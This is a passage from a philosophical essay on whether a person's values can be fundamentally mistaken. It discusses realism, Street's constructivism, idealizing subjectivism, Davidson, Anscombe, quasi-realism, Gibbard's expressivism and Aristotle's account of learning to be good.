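Parfit, a value realist, does make that claim. Chappell compares people who don't care about what really matters with people who ignore evidence. On this view, the Tuesday man wrongly thinks that agony matters less because of its date. Caligula's error is worse because he pursues what he ought to prevent. The error also affects everything he values, since he has no other aim.

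But realists don't have to treat every difference in values as a mistake. In *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, Kirwin (2023) imagines several people entering a professor's study. The janitor notices a banana skin in the wastepaper basket, a botanist notices the rare orchids on the windowsill, and a detective notices a possible crime scene. They notice different things because they know about different things, but everything they notice is really there. Kirwin thinks values are similar, so one person can hear what is good in Beethoven and another what is good in the blues without either being mistaken. She adds that a student who saw tiny pink elephants among the orchids would be seeing something that isn't there.

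Kirwin assumes that values are real and argues only that differences in taste don't refute this. Still, her account helps realists say that Caligula doesn't just have unusual interests. If suffering is bad and he values it for its own sake, he resembles the student who sees elephants.

The man of honour is harder to classify. He could say that honour matters so much to him because he is an expert on it, as other people are on music. This might justify giving honour a large place in his life, but he can be good at recognising honour without knowing how much it is worth compared with human lives.

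Realists also have little to tell Caligula about pain, since he already knows how it feels. They can tell him it is bad, but they can't point to anything else about it that he has failed to notice.

### Street's defence of the Tuesday man

Sharon Street, who defends a form of constructivism, doubts that such people have failed to notice anything. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she argues that the Tuesday man seems irrational largely because we know so little about him. Once we describe him fully, it is much harder to say what error he has made. The critical blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out the two descriptions she considers.

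In one version of the case, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he doesn't mind scheduling an agonising operation for the next day, but on Tuesday he is horrified and tries to escape it. His earlier and later selves want opposite things, almost as if a different person took over his body every Tuesday. We may well object to what the Monday self does, partly because he seems to be hurting someone else.

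On the other description, his attitude to Tuesday's pain stays the same throughout the week. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that he evolved to go through a regular psychological cycle in which he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while walking over hot coals. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. It makes sense for him to have his operations on Tuesdays, when he won't suffer from them.

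The blog post objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to *Tuesdays*. He prefers to have pain when it won't make him suffer, and that happens to be on Tuesdays. To separate the two preferences, it offers him a choice:

- On Tuesday, a machine will give him the complete experience of intense suffering, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he doesn't become detached.
- On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

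If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, so his story doesn't show that the man Parfit described is reasonable. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable himself.

This shows that Indy is the wrong example to defend, but it doesn't identify what mistake a man who was a better example would be making. The blog post relies on the intuition that choosing Tuesday would be irrational, which is the intuition Street wanted to examine. She could reply that nobody has met a person who would choose intense suffering because of the day it falls on, so our intuitions about him may be unreliable. But then she also can't rely on our intuitions about strange people when they suggest that no error has occurred.

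Describing Caligula more fully doesn't make him seem reasonable. But the more we insist that he feels nothing but pleasure at anyone's pain, the less he seems like someone who has made a mistake. Telling him that he is mistaken starts to seem pointless, though we want to stop him just as much as before.

### What Street's constructivism can say against Caligula

Street applies her constructivism to every judgement about reasons, whereas other constructivists leave some values unexplained. John Rawls, for example, derived principles of justice from a standpoint that already treats citizens as free and equal. As Sankaran explains in *Two Essays on Constructivism* (2014), Street thinks a person's judgement about their reasons is true if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of all their *other* judgements about their reasons, and that someone else's judgements can't set the standard.

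People can still be wrong on this view, because what their judgements commit them to depends on the facts. If a woman thinks she has conclusive reason to catch a train, and the last one leaves in ten minutes, she has a reason to hurry even if she thinks she has an hour. Everyone could even be ignorant of a reason they all have. Street also thinks that if someone claims to have conclusive reason to do something but denies, in full awareness, that they have any reason to take the necessary means, they don't really judge that they have conclusive reason to do it.

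Sankaran asks what determines which judgements follow from which. If people's own opinions determined this, whatever seemed to them to follow would follow, so they could never be wrong, even by their own standards. If something outside their standpoint determined it, Street would have to give up the claim that truths about reasons depend only on a person's own judgements. Sankaran proposes that the way a community reasons gives its members' judgements their content. Other people could then correct Caligula about what his aims require, but they still could not show him that his aims were wrong, because he and they might mean the same thing by "reason" and disagree about which reasons he has.

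So Street has to admit that if Caligula is exactly as Gibbard describes him, he has reason to torture people. But other people's reasons depend on their own values, which give nearly all of them strong reasons to hide his victims and lock him up. They can also call him cruel and abhorrent. That judgment comes from their own standpoint, but Street thinks all evaluation comes from some standpoint. Williams says something similar about the cruel husband.

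Street can add that real tyrants are rarely like Caligula. JoJo loves his father, and he may have other attachments that conflict with what he does. If his judgements together imply that his prisoners' pain counts against torturing them, he has a reason to stop. But this reason depends on what he happens to value, since Street, unlike Korsgaard, doesn't think that simply valuing something commits a person to morality.

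Street can't say that a fully coherent Caligula has overlooked something, which realists consider a serious defect in her theory. She thinks there is nothing for him to overlook, and she argues separately, from evolution, against the independent truths that realists believe in.

Real people are also less coherent than Caligula. Someone may believe both that she should help strangers and that she has earned the right to spend her money on herself. If none of her other judgements favours either belief, it is unclear what her standpoint implies.

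### The values a person would have after ideal reflection

Some philosophers think the right values for a person are the ones she would have after ideal reflection, a middle position between realism and taking people's values as they are. Peter Railton and David Lewis published well-known versions in the 1980s. Railton thinks that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want her to want in her actual situation. Lewis thinks, roughly, that something is valuable if we would want to want it after imagining as fully as possible what it would be like. Both versions allow people's present values to be badly wrong without requiring values that exist independently of what anyone would want.

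Joe Carlsmith examines the general approach in *On the limits of idealized values* and calls it *idealizing subjectivism*. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and *because*, they would value it after some idealizing procedure. The word "because" separates the view from realism. A realist can agree that ideally informed people would value friendship, but would say they value it because it is good.

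Carlsmith gives several examples of people whose desires can be mistaken on this view. Denny is about to buy a grand piano, although he knows the money would probably save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would donate the money. Harriet feels a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't. In both cases, an idealised version of the person would want something different. The same might be true of JoJo, if ideal reflection would make him recoil from torture.

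Caligula is different because an ordinary account of ideal reflection doesn't guarantee that he would change. Smith once hoped that all ideal reasoners would converge on the same desires. Without that convergence, this theory implies the same verdict about Caligula as Street's. Carlsmith accepts that it permits some coherent people to pursue suffering or to ignore future agony.

### Two idealised versions of one person

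A person may even have more than one set of ideal values. Suppose Ines has saved £1,000 for a holiday and is wondering whether to give it to a clinic instead. The holiday would bring her 10 units of well-being, and the gift would bring the patients 200. She cares about strangers, but less than about herself, so she multiplies their well-being by a weight *w*. She will give the money away if 200*w* is more than 10, that is, if *w* is more than 0.05. At present *w* is 0.1, so the patients' benefit counts for 20 and she is inclined to give.

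Two experiences could change *w*. She could spend a week on the clinic's wards. She could also read a novel that Carlsmith imagines, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Her idealised self should presumably do both, since full information seems to include what the wards are like and what the novel contains. But the order may matter:

- *Wards first.* She gets to know the patients, and *w* rises to 0.3. When she reads the novel afterwards, its hero strikes her as shallow and she doesn't change her mind. The patients' benefit counts for 60, so she gives the money to the clinic.
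- *Novel first.* She comes to admire its hero, and *w* falls to 0.01. When she visits the wards afterwards, she treats her pity as a weakness and ignores it. The patients' benefit counts for only 2, so she goes on holiday.

Both versions of Ines have the same information and experiences. Each has consistent values and is glad to have them, and each thinks the other was misled by what she encountered first. Anyone who defines the right values for Ines as the ones she would have after ideal reflection has to say which version reflected ideally.

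The theory could require that both versions agree before she has a reason to do something. This would settle some choices. If the same £1,000 would bring the patients 2,000 units, their benefit would count for 600 in one case and 20 in the other, so both versions would give the money away. But it would not settle the choice she actually faces.

It could also use her present attitudes to choose. Ines might now regard the novel as brainwashing and leave it out. But idealising was meant to correct her present attitudes, and someone who refuses to read anything that might change her mind hasn't reflected very well. A third possibility is to ask how an *idealised* Ines would want to reflect, but then we have to choose which idealised Ines to ask. Carlsmith considers all three ways of choosing a procedure (independently of a person's attitudes, by their actual attitudes, or by their idealised ones)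 and finds problems with each.

JoJo's case has the same difficulty. An idealised JoJo might be horrified by torture if he had spent time with the prisoners before he learned to despise them, but might enjoy it even more if he had learned the same facts in his father's company. The actual JoJo started with his father, but it would be odd if that made it the correct order in which to learn.

### Why a person should listen to an idealised self

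There may also be no single point of view from which a fully informed person could appreciate all her possible lives. In 1995, Connie Rosati argued that comparing two lives properly requires knowing what each is like from the inside. But what a life is like depends on the character and outlook of the person living it, including what they don't know. A nun who has never doubted her faith experiences her life partly through that lack of doubt, so someone who also remembered life as a cheerful atheist could not experience it in the same way. Rosati also asked why a person should accept the verdict of a fully informed version of herself who is so different from her.

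Carlsmith illustrates this worry by imagining that full information would require a brain the size of a galaxy, and he calls the version of himself with that brain "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, computing something that Carlsmith can't understand. Galaxy Joe warns him that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith knows that he would agree if he went through the same procedure, but he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone mad.

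Rosati's objection counts mainly against the idea that giving Ines more and more information would eventually produce a version of her whose judgement was final. It doesn't rule out every kind of idealising, since Ines might still learn a good deal from an advisor who knew about both of her options but was otherwise much like her.

David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), asks what justifies appealing to people's idealised attitudes instead of their actual ones. When we want to know the time, we have good reason to trust someone with a clear view of an accurate clock, because that person's judgement is more likely to match the time. A realist can similarly say that reflection helps people see what is really valuable. But someone who thinks that ideal attitudes *make* things valuable can't say this, because there is nothing independent for the attitudes to match. Enoch concludes that such philosophers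 have trouble explaining why they idealise.

Sobel answers that attitudes give people reasons when they are accurately informed, because an informed desire is for the thing as it really is. The man who mistakes petrol for gin has no informed desire for what is in his glass. Sobel thinks this is why people are most willing to rely on their desires about the taste of food, where they know exactly what they like.

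This explains why Ines needs to know what the clinic does with her money, but not which version of her should decide, because both versions want things as they really are. Carlsmith thinks many people find idealising attractive because they have in mind simple mistakes, such as not knowing what is in a glass. In harder cases, people have to decide which of their possible selves to trust, and he concludes that nothing can make this decision for them.

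### Whether knowing what is good settles what to do

Realists seem better placed, since they can say that one version of Ines sees what is valuable and the other doesn't. But even this may not tell her what to do. Suppose that most people use "good" for whatever helps others to flourish, whereas the dictator's court uses it for whatever adds to the ruler's glory. Both groups use the word to praise, advise and decide. Each may be using it for a real property, and each may be right about which actions have that property.

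Street used two such communities in 2006 to argue against realists. Timothy Williamson replied in *Good as Usual* (2025) that both groups could be expressing truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and that they might still disagree about whose distinction was more natural. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Clarke-Doane agrees but thinks this reply doesn't address the practical problem. He imagines a case in which we *ought* to kill one person to save five, but we "ought-twin" not to kill him, where "ought-twin" is a term that plays the same role for another community as "ought" does for us. Someone could know both facts and still wonder which to act on. Saying that we ought to do what we ought to do doesn't settle the question, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do.

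Perhaps one of the two properties is more natural, as being gold is more natural than being gold or a sandwich. Matti Eklund explains in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) why this might not help. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one of them happens to use it for foods that contain a particular chemical element. Its word corresponds to a more natural property, but nobody would conclude that its members had better taste. Clarke-Doane adds that if a property's naturalness is supposed to be a reason to follow it, the other community can say that its own property is natural-twin.

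A realist could instead reply that people who know what they ought to do have settled what to do, and that anyone who still asks what to do has not understood the word "ought". Clarke-Doane replies that if this is a claim about a factual relation called "settling", there will also be a counterpart relation, settling-twin. If the claim expresses a commitment to act, then deliberation ends with a commitment rather than a piece of knowledge.

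Clarke-Doane applies the same reasoning to every kind of ought, including the kind that governs belief, where it seems less convincing. A detective who knows that the evidence points to the butler could ask whether to follow the evidence or some evidence-twin that points to the cook. Most people would say this question has an answer even if she can keep asking it. A realist can say the same about Ines and the clinic. Clarke-Doane has shown that someone can know what they ought to do and still need to decide, but this doesn't mean that every decision is equally good.

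The argument does make it harder for realists to say what the courtiers have got wrong. When the courtiers say that torture is "good", their claim may be true, because in their language it means that torture adds to the ruler's glory. Realists then have to say that the courtiers are guided by the wrong property, not that they have false beliefs about it. The courtiers could say the same about the realists, using their own word for "wrong".

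Clarke-Doane also doubts that people need to know what is good in order to act well. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help and that she can reach him, but not that saving him would be good. Caligula has the same sort of information about his victims and uses it to choose whom to hurt, and if he learned that their suffering was bad, he might use that information the same way.

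## Arguments that total error about value is impossible

Gibbard stipulates that Caligula's only aim is to make other people suffer, but some philosophers doubt that anyone's values could be completely wrong. Even if they are right, a person might still rank good things in the wrong order, as the man of honour seems to, or lack a whole range of values, as JoJo does. So we need to ask which kind of error each argument against total error excludes.

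### What an interpreter has to assume

Donald Davidson argued that we can't find out what people value unless they share many of our values. He made the case in "Expressing Evaluations" (1984) and "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), both collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He started by asking how we could come to understand someone whose language and way of life were completely unfamiliar.

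Suppose such a stranger picks up a glass of clear liquid and drinks it. He may think it is water and want water, or he may think it is poison and want to be poisoned. Either explanation fits what he does, and we can't ask him which is right because we don't yet know what his words mean. Davidson's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. What people say and do depends on their beliefs, their desires and the meanings of their words all at once, so an interpreter can't discover any of these separately.
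2. To make progress, she has to assume that the stranger is largely rational and that most of what he believes and wants makes sense by her own lights. She therefore supposes that he wanted water.
3. She may later conclude that some of his desires are very odd, but only because this makes better sense of everything else he says and does.
4. If nearly all the desires she attributed to him made no sense to her, she would have no grounds for thinking she had identified his desires correctly, or even that he had any.
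5. So anyone we can understand shares many of our values, and we can disagree with them about value only against this shared background.

Davidson concludes that values are as objective as beliefs. Marcia Cavell, who wrote the introduction to the book, explains that he isn't claiming values exist as a special kind of object. Davidson also accepts that what is valuable varies with time, place and local custom. An interpreter has to learn about such differences before she can tell whether she and the stranger really disagree.

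Davidson argues that this method can be objective even though each interpreter relies on her own values. He says this reliance would rule out objectivity only if we had some other idea of what people's beliefs and desires are "really" like, against which we could check her interpretation. He thinks we have no such idea, so the best interpretation is as objective as anything can be. This is a plausible answer to the question of what the stranger values, but not to the question of whether the stranger is right to value it.

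### Whether shared values have to be correct

If Davidson is right, we could not understand JoJo unless we shared many of his values. To conclude that many of his values are correct, we would also have to assume that ours are. But the dictator's courtiers understand each other too, and a courtier who met a stranger would begin by looking for values like his own and might interpret him successfully. If successful interpretation guaranteed that shared values were correct, two cruel people could make cruelty good by understanding each other.

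Davidson also thinks that to interpret people's words, we have to see what in the world around us causes them to speak. If a stranger uses the same word whenever a goat walks past, the word probably has something to do with goats, and it is hard to see how all his beliefs about goats could be false. There is no obvious equivalent for values. We may notice that the warmth of a fire makes him want to stay beside it, but we learn from this only what he wants, not whether it is worth wanting.

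A defender of Davidson could answer that we can't make sense of all our values being wrong, because if the correct values had nothing in common with ours, we could never recognise them as values. Carlsmith's "galaxy Joe", who prefers strange patterns of light to a world of happy puppies, shows how disturbing this possibility is. But value realists can't assume that people would recognise the correct values, so this answer will satisfy constructivists more than realists.

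The argument also may not exclude Caligula. Although he has only one ultimate aim, he needs food, sleep, allies and good information to achieve it. An interpreter who watched him for a week would find most of his choices familiar, and could work out what he believed and what his words meant. If sharing our preferences about means is enough, he is intelligible. If he must also share some of our ends, Davidson needs to explain why an interpreter could not understand him otherwise.

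The argument therefore excludes, at most, people who get every value wrong, and only if we assume that many of our own values are right. The man of honour is easy to interpret because most people value the same things he does. In another essay, Davidson argues that interpreting people also gives us a basis for comparing one person's interests with another's, but according to Cavell he doesn't claim that this would decide the difficult cases. We could know exactly how much more the man cares about honour than we do and still wonder whether he is wrong. JoJo doesn't care about his prisoners, but he loves his father, takes pride in his position and presumably likes a good dinner, so he shares plenty of values with us that an interpreter could use to understand him.

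### The saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe's argument in *Intention* (1957) concerns single desires. She imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. We might ask whether the mud symbolizes something, whether he finds it delightful, or whether he just wants something of his own. If he says no to every suggestion and insists that he simply wants it, Anscombe thinks we can't understand him, because to want something in the ordinary sense, a person must be able to say what is desirable about it.

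The demand is easy to meet. Anscombe holds that good takes many forms and that a person only has to see what he wants as good in some way, even if he is wrong. If he says the mud's rich river smell gives him pleasure, there is no point in asking what he wants the pleasure for, and his answer is complete even if everyone else finds the smell disgusting.

Foot argued for a similar limit in "Moral Beliefs" (1958). She was attacking the view that a person could count anything as good, provided that he commended it and chose accordingly. She pointed out that people can't even be proud of just anything. Someone who claimed to be proud of the sea would puzzle us unless he had some special belief about it, such as that he had saved it from drying up. To be proud of something, a person must think of it as both good and somehow his own. Similarly, Foot argued, nobody can make clasping and unclasping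 one's hands three times an hour a good action just by approving of it. We would need some background that connected it with human good and harm.

Foot also thought people can't decide for themselves what counts as harm. Losing the use of one's hands or eyes is an injury because people need their hands and eyes for almost anything they might want to do. If JoJo said he was benefiting his prisoners by blinding them, he would either have some bizarre false belief or not understand the word "benefit".

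### Whether cruelty passes the test

Anscombe saw that very bad people can meet her demand. She describes some trapped Nazis who are certain to die and spend their last hour preparing to kill a group of Jewish children. When someone asks why, they answer that this is a fitting way for a Nazi to die. Their answer is abominable, but they have said what they see in the action. Anscombe also discusses Satan's resolution in Milton's *Paradise Lost* to make evil his good. He could explain that obedience is slavish, and that he keeps his will free by rejecting what is good.

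Domination therefore passes the test easily. Faraci and Shoemaker imagined JoJo thinking that his cruelty expresses a power suited to his station, much like the Nazis' answer. He could also just say that he enjoys it. People can intelligibly want freedom, power and pleasure, and each is worth something in other circumstances.

Gibbard's Caligula is a more doubtful case. If he enjoys other people's pain, or feels magnificent when he causes it, he can explain why he wants it. But suppose he gets nothing out of it, bears nobody a grudge, sees nothing fine or fitting in it, and can say only that he wants people to suffer. Anscombe would find this as baffling as wanting a saucer of mud. A critic could then accept Gibbard's stipulation that Caligula is consistent but doubt that he *values* suffering, since he may only have a powerful urge to cause it.

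David Velleman objected to this view of desire in *The Guise of the Good* (1992). If Satan has to see evil as good in some way before he can want it, then he is a lover of the good who is mistaken about it. Velleman thought that a properly perverse Satan would want something *because* it was bad. People occasionally seem to have such desires, for example when they smash something they are fond of in a fit of despair. Anscombe could say that even these people see some relief or defiance in what they do, but the more readily she supplies such descriptions, the fewer desires her demand rules out.

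To show that nobody's values could all be wrong, we would need the further premise that a person who sees something as good is always partly right. This is plausible when JoJo enjoys a meal or loves his father. It is much less plausible when the Nazis think it fitting to murder children, because it is not fitting at all. A person could always meet Anscombe's demand and still be wrong every time, as long as other people could understand each mistake.

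The demand also applies only to what people want, so it doesn't exclude people who lack a whole range of values. JoJo can explain what he sees in torture, and nobody has shown that he must also see something in mercy. His cruelty even depends on understanding harm as Foot describes it, since he blinds people because he knows how badly they need their eyes. In "Moral Beliefs", Foot went further and argued that everyone needs to be just, because an unjust man must be constantly vigilant to hide his injustice. But JoJo has guards to protect him and doesn't need to hide. By 1972, Foot herself no longer thought that everyone has a reason to be moral.

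The man of honour has an excellent answer whenever someone asks why he won't apologise. Anscombe asks people to say what is good about what they want, but not whether it is good enough to justify what they give up for it.

### An error that only other people can make

Expressivists face a different problem about total error. They think someone who says "torture is wrong" is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a moral fact. Early expressivists such as A. J. Ayer concluded that moral judgements are neither true nor false. Simon Blackburn wants to keep ordinary talk of moral truth and error without believing in the facts that realists believe in, a project he calls *quasi-realism*.

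He begins with a very modest view of truth, on which saying "it is true that torture is wrong" just expresses disapproval of torture again. A quasi-realist can even say that torture would be wrong if everyone approved of it, because her disapproval extends to imaginary situations where people approve of it. But it is harder to see what attitude she expresses when she says "I think torture is wrong, but I might be mistaken". Blackburn answered in 1998 that people admire certain qualities in anyone who makes judgements, including information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. When I worry that I may be mistaken, I worry that my opinion comes from a defect in one or more of these qualities and that I would give it up if I improved. Blackburn added that it would be "unpardonably smug" to think that only other people have such defects.

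Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), argued that this account fails for people's most deeply held judgements. His argument depends on *stable* judgements, which a person would keep through any series of changes they would regard as improvements. Ridge, in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015), points out that the person's standards may shift during the series. He thinks each change should count as an improvement by the standards the person has at the time, because someone whose judgement is stable in this sense has no rational way to abandon it.

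We can then derive the puzzle as follows:

1. On Blackburn's account, my judgement is mistaken only if some improvement would lead me to give it up.
2. If my judgement is stable, no improvement would lead me to give it up.
3. So none of my judgements can be both stable and mistaken.
4. But other people's judgements can be both. Caligula may judge that he ought to torture people, and he may keep this judgement through every change that he would call an improvement. I can still say he is mistaken, because in saying so I express my own disapproval of torture.
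5. Therefore I know, before I examine any of my values, that I am safe from a kind of error that other people can make.

This looks like the smugness that Blackburn wanted to avoid. The guarantee is also strange because, as Ridge observes, anyone else who accepts quasi-realism can correctly infer that they have the same guarantee. Even Caligula, if he accepted quasi-realism, could conclude that he was safe from stable error.

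### Blackburn's reply and what it leaves out

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused two kinds of change. Stability depends on changes that I would *regard* as improvements, whereas truth depends on changes that *are* improvements. If I admire the wrong qualities, I might keep a false judgement through every change I approved of, even though a real improvement would have corrected it. JoJo, for example, might regard becoming less sensitive to other people's pain as an improvement. If Blackburn is right, the second step of the derivation is false, and I can be wrong in the same way as JoJo.

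However, expressivists must also explain what I am thinking when I suspect that a stable judgement of mine is false. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, reports this objection from Sebastian Köhler. For an expressivist, to call a change an improvement is to approve of it. So if I suspect that a real improvement would change my mind, I suspect that a change I approve of would do so. But if my judgement is stable, no such change would. I can say that Caligula approves of the wrong changes, but I can't coherently think that all the changes I now approve of are wrong.

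Ridge's solution is to distinguish what *would* happen from what *could* happen. I believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, but I can admit that it might not. Similarly, I can believe that my judgement would survive every improvement while admitting that it might not, and so that it might be mistaken. I would contradict myself only if I were completely certain that it would survive. Ridge thinks that anyone so certain would already be smug, expressivist or not.

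Bex-Priestley answers that the problem still arises for modest people. I can ask what would follow if one of my judgements were stable, even if I am not certain that any of them is. An expressivist has to say that the judgement would then be true, since she can't coherently describe a situation in which it is both stable and false. No realist would accept this, because a realist thinks that even after the best reflection I am capable of, I might be as cut off from the truth as Caligula is.

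Bex-Priestley accepts this result and argues that it is harmless. Expressivists can still doubt every one of their moral opinions, even the most basic, and can learn from people who are better at moral inquiry, but they can't believe that their false opinions are incapable of correction. He even considers this an advantage. A realist has to explain how she knows that Caligula, and not she, is cut off from the truth. An expressivist can't coherently think that she might be in Caligula's position, so she doesn't need to answer the sceptic who suggests it.

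This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Caligula can't coherently think that he is cut off either. Bex-Priestley says that he trusts himself because he has some features of a decent moral inquirer that Caligula lacks, not because of who he is. But Caligula could produce his own list of features. If two people disagree and neither can think that they are beyond correction, that doesn't show which of them is right.

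The guarantee covers every kind of total error, but only for values that would survive any change their owner regards as an improvement. If the man of honour were an expressivist and his ranking were stable, he could not think it both stable and wrong, though his neighbours could. The guarantee does not protect Ines, because her decision about the clinic depends on whether she visits the wards or reads the novel first. If she would regard both as improvements, neither decision is stable.

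### People too different to argue with

The puzzle would disappear if other people could not be stably wrong either. This could be so because all thoughtful people would eventually agree, as Smith once hoped, or because moral truth is relative to each person's outlook. Bex-Priestley finds neither option attractive, because he thinks a stable Caligula is possible and is unwilling to call Caligula's moral views true.

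Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, comes closer to relativism. He treats smugness as a vice in moral conversation, at the opposite extreme from having no confidence in one's convictions. People who have to live together need to settle their disagreements, and they should each be as open in the conversation as they expect the others to be. A quasi-realist can do this as well as anyone. Lenman also thinks very few human disagreements are beyond resolution, because even people who differ deeply agree about a great deal. By talking to each other at all, they normally assume some hope of agreement.

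Lenman contrasts these disagreements with an imaginary one between us and the Others, clever creatures in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs are alien and perhaps horrible. When he asks whether the Others are wrong, he answers "Not really, they are just very different". We have no need to share a community with them, and he sees no point in moralising about them.

His account of good conversation is attractive, but it doesn't remove the asymmetry that Egan noticed. Two equally humble people could still be unable to make sense of the thought that they themselves are stably wrong. Lenman's answer about the Others is also easier to accept when they live in another galaxy. JoJo's prisoners live in the same country as him, and if nothing anyone could say would ever change his mind, it would be odd to conclude that he was no longer wrong.

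### Mortis the murderer

Gibbard's own version of expressivism raises the problem of whether we can call even *other* people mistaken if their characters are strange enough. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he argues that when we judge what someone ought to do, we are planning what to do in that person's situation, which includes who the person is. If Alice judges that Jeremy ought to take a drink, she is planning to take a drink if she is ever Jeremy, with his body, beliefs and character. This allows people to disagree, because if Alice planned only for being *herself* in Jeremy's place and he planned for being himself, their plans could never conflict.

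In *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, Daskal (2009) tests this account with a psychopath called Mortis. Mortis prefers to murder people, would still prefer it after ideal reflection, and can't identify any adviser more trustworthy than his own idealised self. Daskal thinks that if we really plan for being Mortis, we have to rely on the only advice Mortis has reason to trust, so we will plan to murder, and we also have to approve of his planning to murder. But we want to say that his murders are wrong. Daskal calls this an "innocent mistake of mental constitution", a mistake someone makes because his character leaves him unable to see what is wrong. He argues that Gibbard can't express this kind of mistake, having already endorsed both the act and the plan.

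Daskal considers two ways to avoid this problem. We might express our disapproval by planning what to do in Mortis's circumstances but with our own characters. But since your character differs from mine, we would be planning for different situations, and we would not be agreeing when we both called the murders wrong. Alternatively, we might plan to feel resentment at Mortis. But suppose someone called Portis has the same character as Mortis and approves of the murders. If we planned for being Portis, we would plan to feel no resentment, for the same reason that we planned to murder if we were Mortis. Portis could also accept that people like us should resent Mortis. He and we would then have the same plans about resentment, even though we disagree about whether the murders are wrong.

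Kurth (2014), in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, replies that Gibbard lets us assess planners as well as plans. People make plans together and rely on each other's advice, so they need to decide whom to trust. Knowing the facts and thinking calmly are not enough, since Caligula may do both, so Gibbard adds that a trustworthy judge must also have a roughly normal character. Mortis doesn't, so we can give his judgements no weight, which Gibbard calls a "parochial" stance. We can then say that murder makes sense given what Mortis is like, but that he is mistaken about what to do and whom to trust.

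Kurth also wonders whether we have to concede so much to Daskal, since perhaps we can imagine being Mortis and still plan not to murder anyone. He sets this doubt aside because Gibbard says little about how to plan for being someone so extreme.

Kurth suggests that Street could use the same method to call Caligula mistaken, even though she thinks her constructivism prevents her from saying so. But she would then mean, like Kurth's expressivist, that Caligula isn't the kind of person whose judgement we trust. This is weaker than the realist's claim that he has missed something. Kurth accepts that this is a modest sort of objectivity. He even accepts that telling Mortis to his face that he is wrong would be browbeating, and thinks we can say it only among ourselves. He adds that critics who want a stronger kind of error are assuming what expressivists deny.

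The appeal to a normal character is the weakest part of this reply. Gibbard means statistically normal, and Kurth admits that it is unclear what to say about a world where the Caligulas outnumber everyone else. "Normal" might always refer to what people are like in the actual world, in which case the Caligulas would be mistaken however many there were. But it is hard to see why it should matter how many people have a certain character. At the dictator's court, where admiring torture is normal, a courtier could use the same test to ignore anyone who objected.

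## How Aristotle thinks people learn to be good

If a person's character affects whether he can see what is wrong with cruelty, it matters how people develop their characters. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, gives the most influential answer, and McDowell took his view of upbringing from it. Aristotle says he is studying virtue to become good, not just to know what virtue is. Yet he warns near the beginning that many people will get nothing out of his lectures.

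### Who can learn from lectures on ethics

Aristotle says in the third chapter of Book I that young people are poor listeners because they have little experience of life and tend to follow their passions. Older people who still follow their passions will learn no more than the young do.

In the next chapter, Aristotle explains what a good listener needs. All inquiry has to start from something we already know, and in ethics "the fact is the starting-point". A man with a good upbringing already knows, for example, that it is shameful to desert a friend, or he can easily come to see it. He doesn't need to know why it is shameful before the lectures begin. For anyone who doesn't have such starting points and can't get them, Aristotle quotes the poet Hesiod, who says that the best man works everything out for himself, a good man listens to sound advice, and a man who does neither is useless.

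In the seventh chapter, Aristotle adds that people grasp some starting points by induction, some by perception and some by habituation. In the ancient commentators' examples, we learn by induction that all men breathe and by perception that fire is hot. It is much less obvious how anyone could *find out* that something is good by doing it repeatedly.

### Becoming just by doing just things

Aristotle begins Book II of the Nicomachean Ethics by distinguishing virtues of character, such as courage and justice, from virtues of intellect. Intellectual virtues come mostly from teaching, while virtues of character come from habit. He argues that nature doesn't supply virtues of character, because habit can't change what a thing does by nature. A stone naturally falls, and throwing it upwards ten thousand times won't train it to rise. But nature does make people able to acquire these virtues, which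 they do through practice, as with skills. People become just by acting justly, in the same way that they become builders by building.

Practice can also make people worse. People become good or bad lyre-players by playing the lyre, which is why learners need a teacher. Aristotle concludes that the habits people form from childhood make "all the difference". JoJo formed his habits by practising at his father's side every working day.

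In the fourth chapter, Aristotle raises a puzzle about this. If people have to do just things to become just, they seem to need the virtue before they can acquire it. He replies that someone can write a grammatical sentence by luck or because someone else dictates it, without knowing any grammar. Similarly, a child can do what a just person would do without being just. To act *as* a just person does, someone must know what they are doing, choose the action for its own sake, and act from a firm and settled character.

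This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain how doing the right things changes a person's motives. A merchant could pay his debts for forty years for fear of the courts, and care no more about justice at the end than at the beginning. Howard Curzer (2002) identifies this gap in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*. Practice easily explains how people form the habit of acting well. Aristotle says elsewhere that people learn from teaching why certain acts are virtuous, and he suggests that music trains the feelings. But it remains unclear how people learn to recognise which acts are virtuous and how they come to want to do them for their own sake.

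### How a child learns to share

Myles Burnyeat's *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good* (1980) offers an answer to both questions. Aristotle says that ethics starts from "the fact", which Burnyeat translates more literally as "the that", meaning the knowledge *that* certain acts are just or noble. "The because" is an understanding of why they are. "Noble" is the usual translation of the Greek *kalon*, which describes an act that is fine or admirable in itself, whatever else the person gets out of it. Burnyeat thinks a good upbringing supplies "the that" and later reflection supplies "the because". One of his examples is a person who says "I have learned that it is just to share my belongings with others", and we can follow a child, Thea, from her first lesson in sharing.

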